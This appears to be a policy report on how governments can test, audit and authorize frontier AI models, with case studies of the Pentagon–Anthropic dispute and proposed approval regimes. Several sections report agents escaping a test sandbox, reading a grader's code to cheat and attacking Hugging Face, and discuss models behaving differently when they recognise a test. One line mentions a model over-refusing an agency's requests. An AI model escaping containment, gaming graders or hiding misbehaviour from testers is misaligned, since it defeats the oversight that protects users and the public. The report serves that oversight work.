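Outside testing avoids relying on the vendor's description, but it takes many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a model does something forbidden, such as revealing another user's data, with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians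 call the "rule of three".

| Failure rate the tester wants to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or higher | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 or higher | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million or higher | About 3 million |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester who sees one failure needs about 4,700 trials, compared with 3,000 if there are no failures.

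Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the model. If 100,000 federal workers each make ten requests a day, a rate just under that means almost 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable for clumsy summaries but not for leaked medical records. Showing that the model would fail less than once a day would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

A computer can run and grade simple trials cheaply. If each one costs one cent, 3 million cost $30,000. But testing whether an agent misuses its access may require a realistic office network and an expert to read what the agent did. If each of these trials costs $50, 3,000 cost $150,000 and 3 million cost $150 million. These invented prices illustrate why testers can measure common failures in simple tasks much more easily than rare failures in complicated ones.

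The trials also have to be independent. A tester could reach 3,000 trials by asking 30 questions 100 times each. If the model nearly always responds the same way to a given question, the tester has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit is close to 10% instead of 0.1%. The result also strictly applies only to the version tested, so when the developer installs a new model, the count starts again unless there is good reason to think it behaves like the old one.

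### Why a test may not resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the model. They rarely are, because nobody knows what federal workers will ask, and attackers look for requests that testers missed. A model could fail on one request in a million from ordinary users and on nearly every request from someone who has found the right wording.

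Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than the product is. OpenAI reduced the safeguards in its July tests to find out what the models could do. It later reported that the UK AI Security Institute had identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a cyber test, two of them involving Sol. That test began on 25 July, when federal agencies had already had Sol for two weeks. The agents worked in simulated networks and were instructed to act as security experts, so the rate in an ordinary office would presumably be lower. Still, an agency would have been better off knowing about this behavior before it connected Sol to anything important.

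A more serious problem is that a model may recognize the test. In the July incident, the agents knew they were being tested on an exercise called ExploitGym. After they got onto the internet, some read its published paper and code to find out how the grader worked. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI was using a different version of the grader, which did not check this.

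OpenAI calls this "metagaming". It is clear evidence that a model can identify a test and adjust its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. It is weaker evidence that models can spot a disguised test, because these agents were openly given a hacking exercise. But a model that can reason this way about a grader might also behave better when it suspects it is being graded.

Test results could badly understate a model's failure rate if the model can recognize when it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 99% of 3,000 trials, only 30 trials reveal anything about its behaviour in real use. It has a 74% chance of getting through all 30 without a failure (0.99³⁰). The tester would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for a model that fails ten times as often in use. Running more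 trials helps only a little, much less than making them harder to tell from real work or checking records of how the model has behaved in actual use.

### Checklists, evaluations and safety arguments

An official could ask for three main kinds of evidence about a model. The most familiar is a checklist of controls. NIST, which publishes the catalogue that FedRAMP draws on, has been drafting "overlays" for AI, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular situation. NIST's 2025 proposal covered generative AI (such as chatbots), predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. An overlay for agents could, for example, adapt the usual rule that employees get only the access they need, so that a meeting-scheduling agent can't open personnel files.

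Controls like this are worth having, and assessors already know how to check them. But a control can be in place without working. OpenAI had turned off internet access for many of its training and test environments, but the agents still reached the internet through an internal service that had its own connection for downloading software packages. An assessor with a checklist could easily have marked "no internet access" as satisfied.

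An evaluation tests the model directly. Capability evaluations measure what it can do, and safeguard evaluations measure how hard its protections are to bypass. A successful attack in a capability evaluation proves that the model can carry it out under those conditions, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better tester or more computing time.

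OpenAI's assessment of Sol shows how much evaluation conditions matter. Before the release, OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks", and that it fell short of the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A different model led the July attack, so the attack doesn't refute this assessment. But in that attack, many agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and the most active ones used an extremely large amount of reasoning. An evaluation of one agent working alone for an hour would have missed much of the danger.

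A structured safety argument, or assurance case, connects the other evidence to a claim. For OpenAI's July tests, the claim might have been that the models could not harm outsiders. The argument would rest on three premises: the models could not reach the internet, they could not combine their efforts, and staff would notice and stop any that tried. The developer would have to give evidence for each premise and say what would make it false.

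This makes it easier to see when an argument no longer holds. An internal OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, which contradicted the first two premises. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. If the argument had been written down, someone would have had a clear duty to stop the tests until the developer repaired it.

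Safety arguments need expert reviewers, though, because a skilled writer can make a weak argument persuasive and no automated scan can detect a missing premise. FedRAMP doesn't have the experts to review such arguments for several developers. Checklists are easier to review but give the official less information about the model, so it makes sense to use them for ordinary security and reserve safety arguments for systems that could do serious damage.

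### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Gathering much of this evidence requires access to the developer's internal information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, such as training records, model internals and staff interviews. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it. The Hugging Face attack, six months after the paper came out, fits this concern well.

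The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with considerable reliance on what the company says | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company's risks | Near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
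| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions and wider coverage of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

FedRAMP's classes depend largely on how much information a company supplies and how often it reports. The AALs focus on how much the auditor has to take on trust, which is closer to what an official needs to know. For example, two developers could supply the same amount of information, one from its own tests and the other from an auditor's.

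Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as management, with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents. Under that approach, GPT-5.6's release would have triggered a review of any finding about ChatGPT that depended on the old model.

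Some of the authors work for organizations that test AI models or sell assurance services, so they have an interest in more audits. But their admission that half of their levels are out of reach makes the proposal more credible. After the July attack, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated how OpenAI's models had misbehaved, which is some evidence that developers can give outsiders deep access when they want to. Arranging the same access on a schedule, before anything has gone wrong, would be harder with a developer that would rather refuse.

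### What an assessor can check now

An approval scheme for models could begin with requirements that assessors can already test, as long as the certificate is honest about the rest.

| Requirement | Can an assessor check it now? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorized staff can copy the model's weights | Largely, with access records and simulated break-ins | A more skilled attacker might succeed |
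| Agencies use the same model version that the testers examined | Yes, with access to the developer's records | The tools and settings must match too |
| Safeguards stop a set of known attacks at a stated rate | Yes | Says little about new attacks |
| The developer reports serious incidents on time | Partly | The assessor may not learn about incidents the developer missed or hid |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly; more convincing if it fails even much easier tasks | Better methods might reveal the ability |
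| An agent stays within its permissions | Partly, by testing the barriers around it | A capable agent may find a way around them |
| The model behaves safely in situations unlike its tests | No | No number of clean trials can settle this |
| The developer has not deceived the auditor | No | Requires AAL-4 |

The first four requirements concern things the developer did or a tester can repeat, and an official could reasonably make them conditions of approval today. The requirements about weights and incident reports matter most for customers outside government, as long as they are written as developer-level conditions.

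An official can ask for test results on a model's abilities and an agent's behaviour, but should treat them as evidence that may soon be out of date. The results should include the number of trials, the tools the model had, the safeguards in force and the computing time used, because a finding of no failures means very little without these details.

An agency can limit the damage a model could do even when nobody can yet check the model's behaviour. A chatbot that drafts letters for an employee to read needs far less proof than an agent that can change benefit payments. If a developer can't show that its agent will stay within its instructions, the agency can give it read-only access, require a person to approve each payment, and disconnect it from everything else. An assessor can test those limits now, although the July attack is a reason to test them with the most capable model available.

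## How much bargaining power does the government have over AI developers?

An agency can ask a developer to prove that only authorized staff can copy a model's weights, but the developer will agree only if it wants the agency's business enough. For the largest AI developers, direct federal sales are a tiny part of revenue. The government still has considerable power over them, mostly because it can influence their other customers and use legal powers that ordinary buyers lack.

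### What the contracts are worth

In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Anthropic's agreement was for two years (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026), so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average.

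The table compares that amount with the revenue of three of the companies, assuming that the other contracts also lasted two years. Anthropic's figure is four times the $17 billion in third-quarter revenue that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's figure comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), and Google's is its parent company's reported revenue.

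| Company | Pentagon contract, at most | Yearly revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 million a year | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | $100 million a year | $13.07 billion (2025) | 0.8% |
| Google | $100 million a year | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have matched the full $200 million in about 26 hours.

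Civilian agencies have paid even less. GSA negotiates one price for the whole government through its OneGov programme. In August 2025, it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year. Anthropic also charged $1, Google charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered 42 cents. If the 24 largest agencies all took OpenAI's offer, the company would receive $24, far less than it costs to run the service. GSA was still signing discounted OneGov deals in October 2026, when *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported one that lasts until September 2028.

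Developers presumably accept these prices because they hope for full-price contracts later. An agency that pays $1 has little leverage if it threatens to stop paying, but it can threaten to bar its staff from using the product and give a rival the chance to win them over.

Future sales could be much larger. If the Pentagon spent 1% of a $916 billion budget on one developer's models, the developer would receive about $9 billion a year, equal to 13% of Anthropic's recent revenue. Smaller developers already have more reason to comply, because a company with $500 million in revenue would get a fifth of that revenue from a $100 million contract. But smaller developers are less likely to have the most capable models.

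In the vendor-choice model, a developer that made a $50 million profit on a contract worth $100 million a year would compare that profit with the cost of meeting a condition. It would pay $5 million for an outside audit, but it would not spend $500 million a year on stronger security at all its data centres for this contract alone. The government can therefore use current contracts to require fairly cheap measures, such as audits and incident reports, but probably not the most expensive protections.

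### What the revenue figures leave out

Government approval can help a developer win other customers. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and a bank that can't inspect a developer so closely may take the clearance as a sign of good security. Classified work also gives a developer experience that most competitors can't get. State agencies and allied governments may also follow federal decisions, as Texas does when it accepts FedRAMP approvals.

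Contractors matter more financially. A defence company that uses AI in its Pentagon work needs a model the Pentagon accepts, and it may prefer to use the same model for everything else. When the government blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

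Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it. The effect on contractors may also outlast the original order. After a court later ruled for the Pentagon, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

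The government also needs the developers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its model, Claude, had "exquisite capabilities", and even the order to stop using it gave the Pentagon six months to switch. In April, while the two sides were in court, White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence. The press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. A developer whose model is clearly better than the alternatives can resist conditions that it would otherwise have to accept.

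### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, national security customers had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial product. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

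In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI tools to the department's staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

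Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The act lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

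At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A contractor could have read this as a ban on using Claude even for a civilian customer's accounts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

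The formal designation followed in early March under two different laws. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the contract wording and said "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent reported that the companies would provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

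### Two courts, two rulings

The California court temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The law at issue concerned sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

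The other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority over it. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering in military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

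The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that such manipulation does not require a bad motive. It did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

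As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider boycott and the president's ban, but an agency can end a contract with the company for lawful reasons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to accept because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are only modest evidence, so in December 2026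 it was far from certain whether the designation would survive.

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. A company that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations has some control over those decisions without being accountable to voters. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits, but few commanders would want to depend on reaching a supplier during an attack.

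The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would build its objections into the model. Michael's memo cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Safeguards had already caused problems for another agency in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

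Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control. It also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a limit to "lawful" use was too weak. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. A manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for a certain use has good reason to refuse to sell it for that use.

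On sabotage, according to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but no practical number of tests can rule out a rare or well-hidden behaviour.

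That concern is reasonable but applies to every developer. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic's refusal made it less trustworthy than its rivals. A developer with strong objections might have more reason to build in hidden limits, but a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections in advance and give up a large customer over them.

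The Pentagon had a strong case for choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker case for punishing Anthropic through other companies. A few days before calling Anthropic a security threat, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply Claude. It is hard to see how he could have believed both that the military needed Claude and that Claude was too dangerous to use.

### Pressure to remove safeguards and to add them

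The dispute shows that a developer can refuse a very large buyer and stay in business, but also that the buyer can quickly find replacements. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Once a capable rival accepts the terms, a developer that still refuses loses the contract without changing what the government does.

In this dispute, the Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove a developer's restrictions. Removing a restriction is often easier than adding a safeguard, because a company can delete a sentence from its terms at almost no cost, while better protection for its weights may require new equipment and staff. Government business had already led to a version of Claude with fewer protections before the dispute began. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude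 Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. This difference may be justified, since an outside company should not read classified prompts.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a problem for developers that train their models to refuse dangerous requests, because this standard safety practice stops a product from performing some functions. The majority was concerned with functions that the Pentagon considers authorized and necessary, so the ruling does not threaten safeguards that the Pentagon has accepted. But a developer that wants to keep a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes now has to consider the risk of designation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same designation. She thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product.

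A Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would use the same purchasing power to get safety information. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and report security incidents, past evasions of safeguards and worrying behaviour by their models. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

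Most of these conditions apply at the developer level, and a $100 million contract is large enough to justify the cost of reporting. The threshold would exclude a developer that supplied the whole government for $1 per agency, even if millions of people depended on its model. The companies would also certify their own information, so the Pentagon would need a way to check it.

### Rules that can change with each administration

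Critics of regulation through procurement object that an administration can rewrite the conditions with little public debate. Federal law exempts contracts from the usual duty to publish draft rules for comment. A separate law requires agencies to invite comments on significant purchasing regulations, but not on every term they negotiate. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in its defence terms since 2024. Hegseth's January memo made them unacceptable, and less than seven weeks later he threatened to blacklist the company over them.

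A new administration could reverse that memo just as quickly. It could also demand restrictions that its predecessor had banned, because presidents may disagree about what counts as an "unbiased" model. Developers would then have to change their terms after an election or maintain a government version that they could adjust without affecting other customers.

The objection is more serious when officials can punish a company for disagreeing. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the government's treatment of Anthropic with simply winding down the relationship. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A good assurance scheme needs contractors to tell the government when a proposed use is unsafe, and they may not do so if they fear blacklisting.

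Defenders of procurement can reply that agencies have to decide what to buy and need clear authority to set terms. Contracts are also much faster than legislation, which matters when models change every few months. Mistakes are easier to correct as well: GSA dropped the broad usage licence from its draft AI clause about three months after proposing it. If Congress had put the same words into a statute, it would have had to pass another statute to remove them.

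Companies can also challenge purchasing decisions in court. Anthropic won its first injunction within a month of the president's order. But the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude on classified networks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a company can lose the customer even if it eventually wins its case.

Quick correction is most useful for technical details, such as which tests a model must pass, but it is a disadvantage when a condition requires expensive investments. Suppose a condition requires a security upgrade that costs $60 million and saves a developer from losing $20 million a year in profit. The condition has to last three years for the developer to break even. If it starts in January 2027 and a new president drops it in January 2029, the developer loses $20 million. A developer that expects this has reason to delay the upgrade, as with CMMC's cancelled deadline.

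### Developers that never sell to the government

Purchasing conditions have the least effect on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of these developers want government business. Reflection, which builds open-weight models, and Nvidia, which publishes some, were among the Pentagon's eight partners in May. But a developer loses nothing by ignoring a federal condition if it can't sell to the government or doesn't want to. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek can't realistically expect to sell to the Pentagon, and a university that gives its model away may have no interest in doing so.

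The government can still set conditions for a company that hosts an open-weight model for an agency. The host can protect the agency's data, test the model and add filters to its answers. These measures don't affect other people who have downloaded the same weights, who can often remove the model's safeguards by training it further. A requirement to protect the weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them.

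Open-weight models also limit how much the government can ask of closed-model developers, because private customers may switch to an open-weight model if the government's conditions make a closed one more expensive or restrictive.

A good open-weight model would strengthen the government's position in negotiations. An agency could keep its own copy, adapt it and use it without the developer's permission, so it would have an alternative if every closed-model company refused its terms. But the agency would need skilled staff and enough computing power to keep improving the model. Without them, the model would soon become outdated, and the D.C. Circuit said the Pentagon could not rely on an outdated system.

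## Which designs for an AI authorization regime have been proposed?

The government has enough bargaining power over the developers that sell to it to require audits and incident reports, and several proposals would use this power. Schoemaker's 2024 paper for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, suggested matching the depth of checks to each AI system's risk. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a safety review. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for legislation published in June, would stop agencies from using untested models. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposed independent testers for the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. In October, Vincent reported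 on a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand about the Pentagon's AI contractors.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What they must show | Who checks | What follows from failure | Product or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Suppliers of AI to the government | Compliance with standards for the system's risk category | Outside auditors for riskier systems; the government gives final approval | No approval | Mainly product |
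| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers that spend $100 million a year on training compute or earn $500 million from AI | A completed evaluation and a green light for release | Undecided, with CAISI at least advising | No federal contracts | Each model, though company size decides who is covered |
| OpenAI | Frontier systems that agencies use | That a recognized safety evaluation has taken place | A recognized evaluator | Agencies can't use an unevaluated system; no pass mark | Product |
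| Federation of American Scientists | Developers that volunteer | Whether a model's cyber abilities exceed a classified threshold | Federally funded research centres; the National Security Agency (NSA) decides | No effect on contracts | Each model |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Information about security and model behaviour | The company certifies its own information | No pass mark | Mainly developer |

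The last column is a judgement about how each design would work in practice.

### Audits for the riskiest systems

CSET recommended audits only for systems whose failure could do serious harm, because audits are expensive. A tool that transcribes staff meetings might need only a statement from its vendor, while one that helps decide who gets benefits would need an outside auditor. The government would sort systems into risk categories, train its buyers and set up a centre of AI expertise to support the assessments. It would also require suppliers by contract to report AI incidents, and would share the reports across agencies.

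The Pentagon's CMMC scheme has much the same structure. CSET's paper warned about untrained buyers and the difficulty of balancing trust against verification, and CMMC had both problems. CMMC also had a shortage of assessors, but a similar shortage should be less severe for frontier AI because there are only a handful of leading developers.

General-purpose models are harder to sort by risk because the transcription tool and the benefits tool might run on the same model, which would then belong to two categories. An auditor could examine the benefits tool thoroughly and still learn little about how the developer trained the model or protects its weights.

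### A green light before a federal contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed selecting developers for review by their size. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that a threshold based on a model's features would soon be outdated, because a system's abilities now also depend on the computing power it uses and the software built around it. Small companies would be exempt, and large ones couldn't avoid review by splitting into subsidiaries.

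The reviews would cover cyberattacks and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would develop the tests. To get federal contracts, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive a "greenlight for release". Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) described this as a review that companies must pass. Carson did not specify who would give the green light or what results a developer would need, and the scheme's strictness would depend largely on both.

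This design has a good chance of helping private customers because the test comes before public release. If evaluators find that a model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks and the developer fixes it, private customers get the fixed model too. But a developer can also release the model without approval and give up its federal contracts. For a company the size of Anthropic, losing those contracts might cost less than delaying a major release.

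Carson also wanted to guard against politicized reviews by barring officials from reviewing a developer's models while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with that developer. Under that rule, Pentagon staff could not have reviewed Claude in 2026. After unauthorized users got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, he also asked for incident reporting whether or not a model has been released.

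By the summer, Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking for much more than a contract condition. In July, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called for mandatory standards with government-run checks, since no private market for independent assurance existed yet. In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* added that government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices, including for models that a developer uses only internally. Private verifiers could take over some of this work later, but only the government could judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough. Officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

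### OpenAI's gate, and whether the tests exist

OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release. Under a separate requirement, agencies would have to keep frontier systems off government computers until the systems had undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies also could not buy other companies' products that rely on unevaluated models.

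OpenAI wants evaluators to test the system as agencies will use it, with its safeguards switched on. That is sensible, but it makes the condition product-level, so a developer could add safeguards to the government version without adding them to the commercial one. OpenAI's wording also requires only that a system be evaluated, so an agency could buy a system that did badly.

If CAISI could not test every model on time, the two requirements together would protect federal workers better than the public. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. If developers submitted 30 models in a year and CAISI could finish only 20, the public would get the other ten untested, while agencies could not use them until another recognized evaluator had examined them.

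OpenAI has an interest in this rule because CAISI already tests its models, while a new competitor might struggle to get an evaluation. Khan (2026) warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the rule could amount to telling the government to buy from "a short list of incumbents". Khan still called it one of the more enforceable parts of the blueprint, since the government controls its own purchases and needs no new legal power to refuse a product.

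Khan's main objection is that the gate depends on evaluations nobody has agreed on. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan thought there were no agreed methods even for measuring cyber and weapons abilities. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it measures, which would give those companies a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous. Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and in June 2026 the government still hadn't settled how to define which incidents companies must report.

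This is a strong argument against requiring proof that a model will never escape human control, but it is weaker against narrower requirements, because assessors can already check who has access to a model's weights or whether its safeguards stop a set of known attacks. An agency could require those checks now and add others as methods improve.

Khan also questioned the need for FedRAMP-style private assessors. Such firms are useful when the government has more products than it can assess itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could do the work sooner, would not depend on the developer for their pay and could use classified information more easily. Khan thought finding experts would be harder than paying for computing power, because AI companies compete for the same people. Private assessors may become necessary if the number of models grows, but it would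 be better to start with government staff.

### Research centres as testers

Under Executive Order 14409, NSA helps write the classified benchmarks and also decides which models exceed them. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes bringing in outside testers from federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government. It names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

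A developer would give one of these centres access to its model. The centre would run the tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each benchmark, it would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The NSA director would then make the final decision. If a model exceeded the threshold, its developer would be asked to give the government up to 30 days' access and then release the model first to "trusted partners", such as companies that defend critical infrastructure. NIST would publish criteria for choosing these partners, so that early access did not simply go to well-connected firms.

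The memo estimates that the testing would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million in each later year. Even $30 million is three times FedRAMP's 2026 budget, but the money would pay for a kind of testing that FedRAMP doesn't do.

These centres can't take money from the developers they test, which removes the conflict of interest that FedRAMP's assessors have. But all four depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI and has been in a bitter dispute with one developer. The department's weapons-testing office recently ended its work with experts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, one of the four. A centre that could lose its funding this way may hesitate to contradict its sponsor.

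Independent testers might make developers more willing to take part, as the memo suggests, but a developer with a worrying model could still decline without penalty. If agencies required the test before buying a model, a developer that refused would at least lose its federal sales.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the rules would be due around the end of June 2027. Vincent reports that it also provides for voluntary security guidance. Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and insiders, while Gillibrand emphasizes the lack of guardrails on the Pentagon's use of AI.

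The companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, describe their security policies, and report sabotage and any actions a model takes without a prompt. They would also have to certify their information every 90 days.

A company would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so the company would decide when they begin.

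OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after its monitoring raised the alarm, so a 72-hour deadline would have changed little. The warning signs in May were more valuable, but OpenAI's leaders did not grasp their significance, so a seven-day deadline might never have started. A rule that required companies to report specified events, such as any agent getting out of its test environment, would work better than one that relies on the company to recognize their importance.

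The bill requires companies to report information about security but sets no minimum standard. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that 2,000 employees can copy its best model. The Pentagon could then demand changes or buy from someone else, but only if its staff read and understood the report. A false certification might lead to a case under the False Claims Act, although it is often difficult to prove that a company knew about a problem.

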